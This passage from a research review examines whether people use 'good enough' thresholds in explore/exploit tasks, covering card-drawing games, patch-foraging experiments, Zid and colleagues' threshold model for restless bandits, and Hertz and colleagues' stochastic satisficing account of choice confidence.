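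Players also explored too much. They drew new cards on 26.7% of turns and began their final run of exploitation on turn 7.6 on average, compared with 19% and turn 5.1 for the optimal strategy. They averaged 1,528 points a game, and the optimal strategy would have earned 1,595.

Sang and colleagues simulated a set of rules to find how well each could score, then fitted noisy versions of the rules to every player's choices. The table lists the main rules.

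| Rule | Best score per game in simulation | Mean BIC | Players it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that falls in a straight line | 1,602 | 326 | 117 |
| High threshold early, lower one later | 1,601 | 336 | 24 |
| One fixed threshold | 1,599 | 378 | 9 |
| Cutoff: draw a few cards, then take the next one that beats them all | 1,392 | 390 | 38 |
| Optimal threshold, with noise | 1,602 | 432 | not counted |

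The remaining rules, which included exploring at random on a fixed share of turns, best fit only three players. The cutoff rule suits the secretary problem but scores badly here, yet it described a fifth of the players, most often with a first sample of just two cards. These players may have been a slightly different kind of satisficer, who took their aspiration level from the first cards they saw.

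A typical player's straight-line threshold began near 81 and fell by almost 1.8 points a turn, ending at about 49. The best-scoring straight line also begins near 81 but falls only a third as fast, ending at about 71. Players stopped late despite their low thresholds because their choices were noisy. With the typical fitted parameters, a player whose best card was 10 points above the threshold would still draw a new one 23% of the time.

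Much of this noise disappeared with practice. By the same calculation, the chance of drawing a new card in that situation fell from about 25% in the first ten games to 6% in the last ten. Average scores rose from 1,492 to 1,553. The threshold did not move closer to the best straight line, because its slope steepened from −1.3 to −1.9. But the late part of that slope is hard to estimate, because few players reach the final turns without a good card, leaving few choices that show what they would have settled for.

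### What players said and how long they took

After the last game, players wrote down the lowest card they would have settled for on six turns. On average, these stated thresholds stayed flat or rose slightly over the turns, while the thresholds fitted to the same people's choices fell. *Learning near-optimal search in a minimal explore/exploit task* (Sang, Todd and Goldstone, 2011), an earlier paper on the same experiment, sorted 188 of the players by their answers. The stated threshold rose for 71 of them, fell for 47 and stayed constant for 19, and the other 51 showed a mixed pattern.

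This weakens the written reports in the restaurant experiment as evidence. People can believe they have a threshold and still describe it wrongly. They were also prompted to think in those terms, because the question asked which card would have "satisfied" them. Sang and colleagues suggest that some players may have reported the value they expected to have found by a given turn, which does rise as the game goes on.

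Response times are a less direct test. After subtracting the time spent moving the mouse between the deck and the face-up cards, the researchers found that players took 1.41 seconds to decide to keep exploring, 1.24 seconds to switch to exploiting and 0.59 seconds to keep exploiting. They argue that a falling threshold explains this order. A player who is still exploring has to check whether the newest card is good enough and whether an older one has become good enough, while a player who has settled has nothing left to check.

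The quick decisions after settling are consistent with satisficing, with maximizing by someone who has understood that exploring again is pointless, or with a habit of repeating the last choice. But players also went back to the deck after settling, 2,538 times in 5,730 games, which neither a strict satisficer nor an ideal maximizer would do.

### Why a threshold does not settle the question

The optimal policy in both experiments is a falling threshold, so a falling threshold would also fit the choices of competent maximizers well. The evidence for something simpler is that people's thresholds differed in shape from the optimal one. In the restaurant task the threshold depended on the proportion of days left, and in the card task it fell too steeply. Players seem to have followed a rule of thumb, becoming less choosy as the end approached, which fits satisficing as a search procedure.

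These departures lowered scores very little. In the card simulations, a single threshold of 79 used throughout the game earned 99.8% of the optimal score, and any fixed threshold from 58 to 90 earned more than 1,500 points. Even the thresholds players stated, which moved in the wrong direction, would have earned 1,589 points, against 1,595 for the optimal ones. A player aiming for the highest total therefore had almost no reason to look for a better rule. Players lost far more points by applying their thresholds inconsistently than by having the wrong ones.

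People can also learn to set good thresholds. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues found that people who searched the same distribution repeatedly came close to optimal play. People whose thresholds move towards the best one with experience seem to be using them to maximize.

Directed exploration predicts the same behaviour. Someone who adds a bonus B to the average value μ of an unknown option will explore whenever μ + B is greater than r, which is the same as having a threshold of μ + B. If the bonus shrinks as the game runs out, the threshold falls. The horizon task gave independent evidence that people's information bonus is larger when more choices remain. Fitting models to the choices in either experiment cannot distinguish a player with such a bonus from one who asks whether the best find is good enough.

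As with the other models of directed exploration, shifting every payoff by the same amount could separate them. To show how badly a fixed threshold can do when payoffs change, Sang and colleagues simulated a threshold of 79 on cards worth 500 to 1,000. The rule accepted the first card every time and earned only 83% of the optimal score. But all of their human players saw cards from 1 to 99.

### What the instructions and the known payoffs leave open

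Participants in both experiments were told to earn as much as they could. Card players also saw after every game how far they had fallen short of the optimal strategy, and they improved. When they exploited, they took the highest card available 98.4% of the time, although the screen made this easy by marking it in red. This behavior counts against satisficing as a goal in these tasks, since a player who wanted only a decent score would have had little reason to keep adjusting. But because the instructions set the goal, the results can't show how many people would have settled for less if they had chosen their own.

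The other limit is that players did not have to learn the value of a known option, because they could see exactly what their best find was worth. They also knew the distribution that new finds came from, which is the kind of knowledge Simon thought real house sellers lack. The experiments show that people can use a threshold sensibly when the values are certain, but in an ordinary bandit task they also have to estimate each arm's reward.

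An experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin comes closer to the conditions Simon had in mind, though it was not a bandit task. As Artinger and colleagues describe it, each option's value was a sum of positive and negative numbers that participants had to work out, and they could change their preferred option at any time. Participants moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when they reached one above their aspiration level. Stopping early could save them the effort of working out more sums. In the card game, stopping saves no effort, because clicking on an old card is as much work as flipping a new one.

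Once players settle on a card whose value never changes, they also have no reason to leave it. Sang and colleagues point out that if cards lost value with each use, people would have to keep deciding whether to stay. Sang tested this variation, along with games of unpredictable length, in *Modeling Exploration/Exploitation Behavior and the Effect of Individual Differences*. When an option can get worse, players can also use a threshold to decide when to give up one that used to be good enough.

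## Staying with an option until its value falls below a threshold

A player who settles on a face-up card never has to reconsider, because the card keeps its value. In a restless bandit, the arms' payoffs drift, so the player also has to decide when to leave an arm that was good. Animals face the same decision when the place where they are feeding runs low. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, often describe it with a threshold rule, in which the animal stays until the yield drops below some standard. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, built a model on this rule and fitted it to people playing ordinary restless bandits. It described their choices better than the standard model, in which people compare the arms.

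### When to leave a tree

Biologists call a place with food a patch. The classic theory of when to leave one is the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. It applies to a forager who wants as much food as possible per unit of time and whose next patch will be much like the present one. A forager who stays gives up the chance to gather food elsewhere, so it should leave when its rate of gathering in the current patch falls below its average rate across the whole environment.

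Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, studied how people learn to make this decision. They designed a game that other researchers have reused, including in *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*. The player stands at an apple tree and chooses whether to harvest it or leave. Each harvest from a tree is smaller than the last, and the player earns nothing while walking to a new tree. In the PET study, the walk took 6 or 12 seconds, and each harvest was 88% or 94% as large as the one before.

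Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first harvest from a tree gives 10 apples, each later harvest gives 88% as many as the one before, and a harvest takes 3 seconds. If the next tree is 6 seconds away, the player earns most by harvesting each tree five times, which brings in an average of 5.6 apples per 3 seconds, including walking time. The fifth harvest gives 6.0 apples, but a sixth would give only 5.3, which is below the average, so the player should leave. If the next tree is 12 seconds away, the best average falls to 4.5 apples per 3 seconds, and the player should harvest seven times.

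This player is a maximizer who uses a threshold that depends on the environment. The threshold should be higher where apples are easier to get. Constantino and Daw varied how much reward people gave up by staying from one block of the game to the next, and people adjusted their behaviour accordingly. Constantino and Daw then compared two accounts of how people learned to do this. In the first, people estimate the threshold as an average of their past rewards. In the second, temporal-difference learning, which is the leading account in neuroscience, people learn the value of each action step by step from prediction errors. The threshold account explained individual choices better.

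However, people do not adjust perfectly to changes in their environment. Garrett and Daw (2020), in *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions*, used a game in which players accept or refuse prospects one at a time. Players changed their preferences more when the environment improved than when it got worse. People who adjust this way would stay too choosy for a while after the environment gets worse.

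The marginal value theorem also assumes that foragers cannot choose which patch they reach next, as Zalabak and colleagues (2026) point out. *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior* (2021) describes a game without that restriction. Sixty people steered a pirate ship between three islands and dug for gold. Each dig left less gold on the island, while the other two islands refilled, each at its own speed. Players who could choose where to sail went more often to the islands that refilled quickly. The model that best explained when players left an island included both the overall reward rate and what they knew about the other islands. So people can consider the alternatives when deciding whether to leave.

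All of these games resemble natural foraging, with options that run down predictably or arrive one at a time. That design may encourage people to use a threshold. Zid and colleagues instead used restless bandits, where all the arms are available at once and payoffs rise as well as fall. Psychologists normally model these tasks by assuming that people compare the arms.

### One learned value and one personal threshold

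The threshold model of Zid and colleagues keeps a single value, v, for the arm the player is on, and updates it after each payoff by the delta rule, with learning rate α. The chance of choosing the same arm again depends on how far v is above or below the player's threshold, ρ:

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v − ρ)))

As before, β sets how consistently the player follows the rule. A player who leaves picks one of the other arms at random, and v then resets to ρ because the player has no opinion yet about the new arm. The model discards the old arm's payoffs. At the start of the game, v is 1, the highest possible payoff.

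This is the acceptance rule from the restaurant experiment, except that the player has to learn v from hits and misses and ρ stays the same throughout the game. Unlike in the foraging theory above, ρ does not follow the average reward. Zid and colleagues treated it as a fixed personal trait because real foragers often leave earlier or later than the theorem prescribes and people seem to have lasting preferences about how much to explore.

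The standard competing model has two parameters. It updates only the chosen arm's value, using the delta rule, and turns the values into choices with softmax. All its values start at 0. The table shows both models over the first four trials of a two-armed game, using invented parameter values (α = 0.4 and β = 6 for both models, and ρ = 0.5 for the threshold model).

| Trial | Choice and payoff | Threshold model: v | Threshold model: chance of staying | Comparing model: values of A and B | Comparing model: chance of staying |
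|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pays 1 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.40 and 0 | 92% |
| 2 | A pays 0 | 0.60 | 65% | 0.24 and 0 | 81% |
| 3 | A pays 0 | 0.36 | 30% | 0.14 and 0 | 70% |
| 4 | B pays 1 | 0.70 | 77% | 0.14 and 0.40 | 82% |

After two misses in a row, the threshold model predicts that the player will probably leave A. The comparing model predicts that the player will probably stay, because A still looks better than B, which has not yet given a reward. On trial 4 the player has moved to B. The threshold model starts again from 0.5 and keeps no record of A, while the comparing model still uses A's rewards as the comparison for B.

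The models' predictions differ more later in a game, when the player has tried both arms. If the player is on A and values it at 0.6, the threshold model gives a 65% chance of staying, whatever B's value. The comparing model gives a 92% chance if B's value is 0.2 and a 14% chance if it is 0.9.

With two arms, someone who leaves A can only go to B, so the two models differ only in when they predict people will leave. With three or more arms, they also differ in where they predict people will go.

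### What made people leave an arm

Zid and colleagues ran five experiments. In the first, 258 people recruited online chose 300 times between two decks of cards. Each deck was a mixture of aces and twos, and each ace earned two cents. The mixtures changed slowly, and the players knew that they would change. On average, players chose the better deck 77% of the time and switched decks on 20% of trials. They stayed with a deck 93% of the time after drawing an ace and switched 39% of the time after drawing a two.

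The researchers first predicted each choice to stay or leave from the true success rates of both decks. Someone who compares the decks should stay more when the current deck is good and leave more when the other deck is good. The current deck's success rate had a significant effect in 118 of the 254 people analysed, and the other deck's had a significant effect in the expected direction in 11. Only 3 people showed both effects. For 174 people, a formula with only the current deck's success rate had a better BIC than one with both.

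More than 3 people probably compared the decks. The researchers corrected for testing 254 people at once, which made it hard for any one person's result to reach significance. By the same test, more than half the players showed no significant response even to the deck they were playing, although almost all of them did better than chance. The counts show that the current deck mattered much more than the other one, but they don't reliably measure how many people ignored the other deck completely.

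Another objection is that players could not see the true success rates. Players' beliefs about the deck they are not playing come from earlier visits, so the true rate is a worse measure of belief for that deck than for the one they are playing. To address this, Zid and colleagues repeated the analysis using the beliefs of two simulated ideal learners, one of which knew how the decks drifted, and got the same result.

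Old information was also still useful in this game. In the researchers' formula for a learner who knew about the drift, beliefs about an unplayed deck move slowly back towards 50%. With the first experiment's settings, a belief would move only about 5% of the way back in ten trials. A player who had found the other deck to be good could have relied on that for a long time, so ignoring it would have hurt their performance.

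Payoff levels provided a second test. A softmax chooser switches most when the decks are hard to tell apart, so the softmax model predicts the same amount of switching whether both decks pay 90% of the time or both pay 10%. A threshold chooser switches most when both decks are bad and seldom when both are good, so the threshold model predicts much less switching when both pay 90%. A shift in all the decks together would reveal an aspiration level, although here it came from random drift rather than from the experimenters.

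The analysis divided the games into 774 stretches of 100 trials and measured the decks' total payoff and how different they were. People switched less when the decks paid well. They switched most when the difference between the decks was moderate, whereas the comparing account predicts the most switching when the difference is smallest. Across seven features of these patterns, people's behavior was much closer to the threshold account's predictions than to the comparing account's, though it matched neither perfectly.

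### Where people went when they left

The third experiment had 270 players and three arms, and its payoffs changed faster than in the first. When leaving an arm, a player who compares arms should usually switch to the better of the other two. Depending on the method of analysis, between 5 and 18 people (2.4% to 7.8% of those tested) did this reliably. Chance would produce about 2.5%. This is strong evidence against players fully comparing the arms, and it does not depend on which model fits better.

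However, the choice of a new arm was not random for everyone. Between 35 and 46 people favoured one of the two alternatives, and most of them favoured the worse one. Zid and colleagues suggest that these people may have preferred the arm they had gone longest without trying. Players spend most of their time on good arms, so an arm they haven't tried for a while is usually a bad one. People also tended to go back to the arm they had last been exploiting. Both patterns require a memory that the threshold model lacks.

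A preference for the neglected arm looks like directed exploration. In a restless bandit, the player becomes less certain about an arm with every trial spent elsewhere, so an uncertainty bonus would attract them to the arm they tried longest ago. None of the 18 models that Zid and colleagues fitted to the first experiment had an uncertainty bonus. Eight were comparing models, seven were threshold models and three tracked beliefs about sudden changes in the payoffs, but even these three chose by expected payoff alone. The paper calls directed exploration a promising addition to the threshold model.

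An uncertainty bonus would also sometimes draw people away from an arm that is still giving high rewards, just because they have not checked the others for a while. A threshold player leaves a good arm only by chance. The paper's results therefore show that a threshold model does better than several kinds of value comparison, but not that it does better than the models in which directed exploration had succeeded in other tasks.

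### Linked payoffs and more arms

In the second experiment, 95 people chose between two arms whose success rates always added up to 100%. Zid and colleagues expected this to favour comparison, because anyone who knows one arm's rate also knows the other's, and because the arms' combined success rate never changes. The threshold model still fitted better, with an AIC of 14,117 against 14,746 for the standard model that compares the arms.

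Linked payoffs make it harder to tell the two accounts apart, though. If the current arm is worth v, the other is worth 1 − v, so the current arm is better whenever v is above 0.5. Someone who understood the link and compared the arms perfectly would behave like someone with a threshold of 0.5. The comparing model in this experiment did not use the link, since it learned about each arm only by choosing it. Its poor fit shows that people did not learn about the two arms separately, but they may still have compared them.

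The fourth experiment gave 150 people two, three or four arms, with 50 people in each group. The threshold model's advantage in AIC grew with the number of arms, from 347 with two to 455 with three and 492 with four. One explanation is that tracking a single value saves more effort when there are more arms. But each group had different people, and more arms may just make the models easier to tell apart, as the researchers acknowledge. When someone leaves an arm, their next choice reveals more about their rule if they have three other arms to choose from instead of one.

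In the fifth experiment, 29 people played a two-armed game in the laboratory, once by touching the screen and once by looking at their choice. The threshold model again fitted the group better, but the difference between individuals' scores was not significant in this small sample.

### Long runs and people who never switched

Zid and colleagues also simulated both fitted standard models on the decks of the first experiment. People switched on 20.0% of trials, the threshold model on 20.3% and the comparing model on 22.7%. On average, people chose the same deck 4.31 times in a row, the threshold model 4.33 times and the comparing model 4.18 times.

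The averages hide a mixture of short runs, in which people tried each deck, and long runs on one deck. People's long runs lasted about 15 trials on average, as did the threshold model's, but the comparing model's lasted about 12. Neither model matched the short runs, because both switched decks more quickly than people do when exploring.

Four of the 258 people chose the same deck 300 times in a row. The researchers had left them out of the fitting because their parameters could not be estimated, which made them a useful test of whether either model could predict behaviour it had not been fitted to. In 25,400 simulated games, the threshold model produced 178 players who never switched, and the comparing model produced 4. The researchers estimated that a group of this size would include at least four such people in about 11% of experiments under the threshold model, and in fewer than one in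 a million under the comparing model.

Someone with a very low aspiration level would never switch, and neither would someone who wanted to finish quickly. All four had passed a practice round in which they had to switch at least twice and win more than 42% of the time, so they understood the game. We cannot tell from their choices whether they were content with their deck or had stopped paying attention.

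These simulations also used only the standard comparing model, which has no repetition bias. People tend to repeat choices whatever the reward, and adding a term for this habit would produce longer runs and more players who never switch. The simulations therefore show only that the simplest comparing model switches too much. Ruling out comparison would have required simulating the best-fitting comparing model.

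### How much better the threshold model fits

The best comparing model has a repetition bias with two parameters, one for how quickly the habit builds up and one for how strongly it affects choices. In the first experiment it had a lower AIC than the simple threshold model. The table gives the scores for the threshold model and five comparing models, summed over the 254 people. The AIC scores are from the paper, but the BIC scores were calculated for this report from the paper's log-likelihoods, with 300 trials per person.

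| Model | Parameters per person | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold model | 3 | 47,675 | 50,496 |
| Standard comparing model | 2 | 49,840 | 51,724 |
| Comparing, with different learning rates for wins and misses | 3 | 49,450 | 52,272 |
| Comparing, with unchosen values that fade | 3 | 47,887 | 50,708 |
| Comparing, with a one-parameter habit | 3 | 48,028 | 50,850 |
| Comparing, with a two-parameter habit | 4 | 47,351 | 51,115 |

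On AIC, the comparing model with the two-parameter habit beats the simple threshold model by 324 points. On BIC, the simple threshold model wins by 619 points and comes first in the table. The reason is the heavier penalty, which for 300 trials is 5.7 points per parameter instead of 2. (Using all 76,200 trials as n would put the standard comparing model slightly ahead of the threshold model, but each parameter describes one person and rests on that person's 300 choices.)

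Zid and colleagues used BIC in their analysis of the two decks' success rates because the formula with both decks generally had the better AIC even after they had scrambled the success rates. But they used AIC for the models of learning and choice.

The threshold version of each extended comparing model always had a better AIC than the original. Adding the two-parameter habit to the threshold model gave the best AIC of all, but its lead over the comparing model with the same addition was tiny. The median AIC per person was 168.64 against 168.85, and the average difference was 0.9 points. That difference was statistically significant across 254 people (p = 0.009), but for a typical person the two models explain the choices about equally well.

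BIC reverses this result. The threshold version has one more parameter, ρ, than its comparing counterpart, and the heavier penalty turns its average lead of 0.9 points into a deficit of about 2.8. So BIC favours the threshold model when neither model includes a habit and the comparing model when both do, but it ranks the simple threshold model above both of the larger ones. The fits support a simple rule that mostly ignores the other arm, but they give much less support to the claim that people who also have a habit of repeating their choices are using a threshold.

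The close fit of the comparing model with fading values supports the same conclusion. In this model, the value of an arm shrinks towards 0 while the player is on the other one. If the value fades quickly, the player is soon comparing the current arm with a value near 0, which is close to using a threshold. The model has as many parameters as the simple threshold model and scores only 212 points worse on either criterion, less than a point per person.

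*A Foraging-Theory-Based Model Captures the Spectrum of Human Behavioral Diversity*, a 2025 preprint, also favours a threshold model, in a dataset of 1,000 people. Even the best model that compares options understated the differences between people, and its estimates predicted their behavioural health measures less well. These results are a practical reason to prefer the threshold model, even if people do not literally use a threshold. No reply to Zid and colleagues or re-analysis by another group seems to have appeared since their paper came out on 31 July 2026, though the data are public.

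### Ignoring the other arm can cost money

Zid and colleagues tuned both standard models to earn as much as possible on the decks that players in the first experiment had seen. The comparing model earned more and chose the better deck more often, by 18 percentage points on average. A threshold is the best policy in the apple game, but in this bandit a fixed threshold with a random choice of the next deck earned less, so its performance doesn't seem to explain why people used one.

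Among the players themselves, however, the threshold models' advantage in fit had no relationship with how often a person chose the better deck (r = −0.01) or how far their winnings exceeded chance (r = 0.03). Players who compared the decks may have compared them poorly, or the fits may be too close to sort people into two groups. The second explanation is quite likely, because the best models were less than a point apart on average.

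Zid and colleagues think people use a threshold because it takes less effort, and they note that higher stakes or an easier task might lead more people to compare the arms. They did not test bandits with fixed payoff rates, where experiments have found evidence that people make this comparison. They also did not test payoffs that change suddenly or vary in size, or games that also show what the unchosen arms would have paid.

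Payoffs that vary in size would be a useful test because experimenters can raise or lower them freely, whereas a success rate cannot exceed 100%. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020) describes a restless bandit with four arms in which people were choosing the best arm 49% of the time after five trials, and about 68% of the time overall. Someone who leaves a poor arm and picks one of the other three at random often lands on another poor one, so it would be interesting to see how closely a threshold model could match these players' accuracy.

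### Whether the threshold is an aspiration level

Zid and colleagues write about foraging and saving effort, and the word "satisficing" does not appear in their paper. Calling their players satisficers is therefore an interpretation. The model behaves much like a satisficer, except that Simon's satisficer adjusts its standard with experience, while ρ is constant. One version of the model does let ρ fall while the player stays with an arm, but ρ returns to its old level when the player leaves.

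The obstacle is that ρ could be either the payoff a person considers good enough or a rough guess at what the other arms pay. Someone who thinks the other deck probably pays about half the time, and stays while the current deck does better, is comparing the two decks using a crude estimate in place of a learned value. With two arms, the formula for this person is the same as the threshold rule with ρ = 0.5. Zid and colleagues themselves write that ρ could reflect the background rate of reward or the expected value of the alternatives.

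Habit can also shift the estimate of ρ, as in any threshold model without a term for habit. Suppose this person has β = 6 and a constant tendency to repeat choices that adds 1.2 to β × (v − 0.5) in the formula. They will leave at the same point as someone with a threshold of 0.3 and no such habit.

The strongest sign that ρ measures something about the person is that people's thresholds in the touchscreen and eye-movement versions of the laboratory experiment had a correlation of 0.79. The correlations for the learning rate and β were lower, at 0.45 and 0.35, and in the comparing model they were 0.42 and −0.06. But the two versions were blocks of the same experiment, and only 29 people took part. Witte and colleagues tested whether measures of exploration were stable over six weeks, which is a harder test.

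One would also expect ρ to be stable if it mainly reflects how often a person switches. Witte and colleagues found that switching frequency, which can be calculated without a model, was their most stable measure. *Individual differences in sequential decision-making*, a 2025 preprint, similarly found that 1,001 people playing a three-armed restless bandit differed mainly in how much they explored. People may explore little because they are easily satisfied, think the other arms are no better, or repeat choices out of habit, and any of these would give them a low estimated threshold.

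Telling players that another arm pays more would help here too, because players whose threshold ρ is a guess at what the alternatives pay should then raise it. Zid and colleagues gave their players no such information and paid them for every ace, so players had no reason to stop at a particular score.

The model also leaves out how much evidence a player has about the current arm. Two arms with the same v are equally likely to be chosen again, even if one value is based on fifty trials and the other on two. A player who cares whether an arm is good enough might reasonably try the less familiar arm again, because it could still turn out to be much better or worse than it looks.

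## Judging options by their chance of being good enough

A player who compares an arm's average payoff with a threshold ignores how much the payoffs vary. An arm's payoffs can average more than the threshold and still often fall below it. Hertz, Bahrami and Keramati (2018), in *Stochastic satisficing account of confidence in uncertain value-based decisions*, give the example of a commuter who has to be at work by a certain time. The route that is quickest on average may be a bad choice if its traffic is unpredictable, so the commuter might ask which route is more likely to get them there in time. The paper turns this question into a model called stochastic satisficing and tests it on people's choices in a bandit task and their confidence in those choices.

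### The chance of passing a threshold

If an arm's payoffs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average m and standard deviation σ, the chance that one payoff exceeds the threshold T is

P(payoff > T) = Φ((m − T) / σ)

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the formula for Thompson sampling. The rule comes from Reverdy and Leonard (2014), in *Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems*, who considered a player who wants payoffs above a threshold. With normally distributed payoffs, this player faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the value of each arm is (m − T) / σ.

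In Hertz and colleagues' first experiment, the good arm averaged 65 points and the bad arm 35, and each had a standard deviation of 10 or 25. The table gives each arm's chance of passing two illustrative thresholds.

| Arm | Chance of more than 50 points | Chance of more than 35 points |
|---|---|---|
| Good arm, standard deviation 10 | 93% | 99.9% |
| Good arm, standard deviation 25 | 73% | 88% |
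| Bad arm, standard deviation 10 | 7% | 50% |
| Bad arm, standard deviation 25 | 27% | 50% |

With a threshold of 50, more variance puts more of the good arm's payoffs below 50 and more of the bad arm's above it, so a noisy chooser would confuse the arms more often when either one varies more. With a threshold of 35, the bad arm's average equals the threshold, so half its payoffs are above it however much they vary.

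In the usual model, a risk-averse maximizer instead subtracts a penalty for variance from each arm's value, so more variance makes the bad arm even less attractive and the good arm easier to pick out.

In stochastic satisficing the player still compares the arms, so it is not satisficing in the strict sense. Someone with a threshold of 50 who has found an arm that passes it 73% of the time would prefer one that passes it 93% of the time. A strict satisficer would need a second standard for how high that chance must be.

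### Two doors and one confidence scale

Hertz and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. On each trial, participants chose between two doors by clicking on a 12-point scale. Each half of the scale stood for one door, and a click further from the middle meant more confidence. The chosen door then opened to show a reward between 1 and 100 points.

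The first experiment had 240 trials. Four of its blocks covered the four combinations of variance, and the payoffs changed gradually between blocks without announcement. The researchers recruited 88 people for this experiment and 33 for the second. They excluded 16 people who performed at chance and 9 who always reported the same confidence, leaving 96 across both experiments. The analysis of the second experiment included 31 people, so the first should have included 65, but the totals in the paper's table of model scores imply 63.

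The researchers analysed trials 10 to 25 of each block, when people had mostly learned which door was better. People chose the good door less often when its payoffs varied more (p = 0.00001), and also when the bad door's payoffs varied more (p = 0.026). The second result contradicts the risk-averse model.

However, a player who tracks only averages would also make more mistakes when payoffs vary, because their estimates of those averages would be less accurate. The model that best fitted the choices had an average learning rate of 0.56, so the latest payoff counted for more than half of a door's learned value. At that rate, the learned value fluctuates around the true average with a standard deviation of about 6 points when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 10, and about 16 points when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 25.

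A careful maximizer could show the same pattern for another reason. *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* (Frömer, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people combine what they learn about an option with what they expect of options in general. Suppose a player expects doors to average 50 points, give or take 15, and sees four payoffs from each of two doors, averaging 65 for one and 35 for the other. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 10, the player's best estimates of the doors' true averages are 63.5 and 36.5. If the standard deviation is 25, the estimates are about 59 and 41. The greater uncertainty pulls both estimates closer to 50, which makes the good door look worse and the bad door look better, even though the player has no aspiration level. In the paper's experiments, people chose between pairs of consumer items. As this account predicts, they were more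 likely to choose the item they had seen for longer when both items were valuable, and less likely when both were poor.

The payment scheme may also have encouraged some satisficing. People received a fixed payment, plus a bonus if they collected more than 10,000 points over 240 trials, or about 42 points a trial. Opening doors at random in the four main blocks would earn about 50 points a trial, so someone who only wanted the bonus had little reason to learn which door was better.

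### Six models of the choices

Hertz and colleagues fitted six models to each person's choices, all of which used softmax.

The "Reward" model learns each door's average payoff by the delta rule. The "Utility" model also learns the variance, by a similar rule, and subtracts a penalty for it. The "SSAT" model (for stochastic satisficing) learns both, but values each door by the chance that its payoff will exceed a threshold T.

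The other three models, which have "-T" in their names, add one assumption to these. While the player is using one door, the value of the other drifts towards T:

Q(unchosen, new) = Q(unchosen, old) + α × (T − Q(unchosen, old))

SSAT-T uses the same T as the target of the drift and as the standard a payoff has to pass. The table gives each model's total WAIC score for choices (lower is better) and the average share of the variation in each person's confidence that it explained (R², higher is better).

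| Model | WAIC, experiment 1 | WAIC, experiment 2 | Confidence R², experiment 1 | Confidence R², experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 14,273 | 3,971 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Utility | 14,320 | 3,803 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| SSAT | 14,047 | 3,957 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Reward-T | 13,518 | 3,629 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Utility-T | 13,813 | 3,770 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| SSAT-T | 13,695 | 3,703 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Reward-T fitted the choices best in both experiments. In the first, it beat SSAT-T by 177 points, or 2.8 per person (p = 0.0002). In the second, it led by 2.4 points per person, which was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Drift improved every model, but it improved the Reward model most, by 755 points in the first experiment. Without drift, the SSAT model beat the Reward model in both experiments, so the choices support satisficing only if the Reward model leaves out drift.

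People's choices also don't show whether they cared less about points above some level, like the house seller whose satisfaction levels off. For the first experiment, Hertz and colleagues tested a version of Reward-T in which each extra point brings a little less satisfaction, and it fitted almost equally well as the original (214.51 against 214.57 per person).

### Confidence follows a different rule

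The researchers fitted the models to each person's choices, but not to their confidence ratings. They then calculated the value each model gave the chosen door on each trial and measured how well it predicted the person's confidence. SSAT-T predicted confidence best in both experiments.

In the first experiment, people who chose the good door were more confident when its payoffs varied less, and the bad door's variance had no significant effect (p = 0.89). People who chose the bad door were less confident, and neither door's variance had a significant effect. A threshold near 35 predicts this pattern. With that threshold, higher variance lowers the good door's chance of being good enough from 99.9% to 88% and leaves the bad door's at 50%. But SSAT-T explained only 24% of the variation in confidence, compared with 21% for Reward-T (p = 0.03).

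In the 160 trials of the second experiment, the bad door always averaged 35 points with a standard deviation of 10, while the good door averaged 57 or 72 with a standard deviation of 5 or 20. A door that averages 57 with a standard deviation of 5 and one that averages 72 with a standard deviation of 20 both have an 84% chance of paying more than 52. Someone who judged doors by their chance of paying more than 52 would be equally confident in both, while someone who judged them by their averages would prefer the second.

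People were about equally confident in these two doors (p = 0.68). They were most confident when the good door had the high average and low variance, and least confident when it had the low average and high variance. SSAT-T was the only model whose simulated confidence matched this pattern. It explained 41% of the variation, compared with 35% for Reward-T (p = 0.02).

A non-significant difference among 31 people does not show that they were equally confident in both doors. The tie also depends on a threshold of 52 points, but the average threshold fitted with SSAT-T was 0.41, or 41 points if 1 stands for 100 points. At 41, the true chances of passing are 99.9% for the steadier door and 94% for the other. The simulated model may still have produced a tie because its learned averages and variances fluctuate. Someone whose confidence depended on a door's average minus one standard deviation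 would also rate the two doors equally, at 52 each.

People reported their choice and their confidence with the same click, so the confidence ratings may reflect more than a judgement about payoffs. Confidence correlated only weakly with response time (average correlations of −0.05 and −0.07), but more strongly with how consistently people had chosen the same door over five trials (0.26 and 0.44). People may become more confident in a door because it keeps paying well, or because they keep choosing it. None of the six models included a repetition bias, so the fits cannot separate these explanations.

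Hertz and colleagues concluded that people use parallel processes to make choices and to evaluate them. In their account, people choose mainly by average payoff but are more confident in a choice that is unlikely to disappoint, perhaps because it is easier to justify to themselves or others. The evidence suggests that people use a "good enough" standard when they judge a choice they have made, but it is less clear that they use one when choosing. In the second experiment, a model that tracked variance best fitted some people's choices, while a model that did not best fitted others'.

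Other research on confidence does not use an aspiration level. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2026), in *Confidence phenotypes*, started from the idea that confidence is the estimated probability that the chosen arm is the better one. For two arms, this probability has the same formula as the chance of choosing an arm under Thompson sampling. Across three datasets with 89 people, a model that combined this probability with overall certainty about the arms' values described 65 of them better than the probability alone. The probability alone failed mainly when people had chosen the worse arm, because they stayed more confident than it predicted.

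Comay and colleagues also ran a 15-person experiment with variances copied from Hertz and colleagues, and the combined model again beat models that ignored uncertainty. They did not test whether the chance of passing a threshold explains confidence in choices, so the two accounts have not been compared directly. If people rate their confidence by comparing the arms, it should drop when the unchosen arm is more uncertain. Hertz and colleagues found no such drop in their first experiment for people who chose the good door, which favours their account.

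### What the drifting threshold represents

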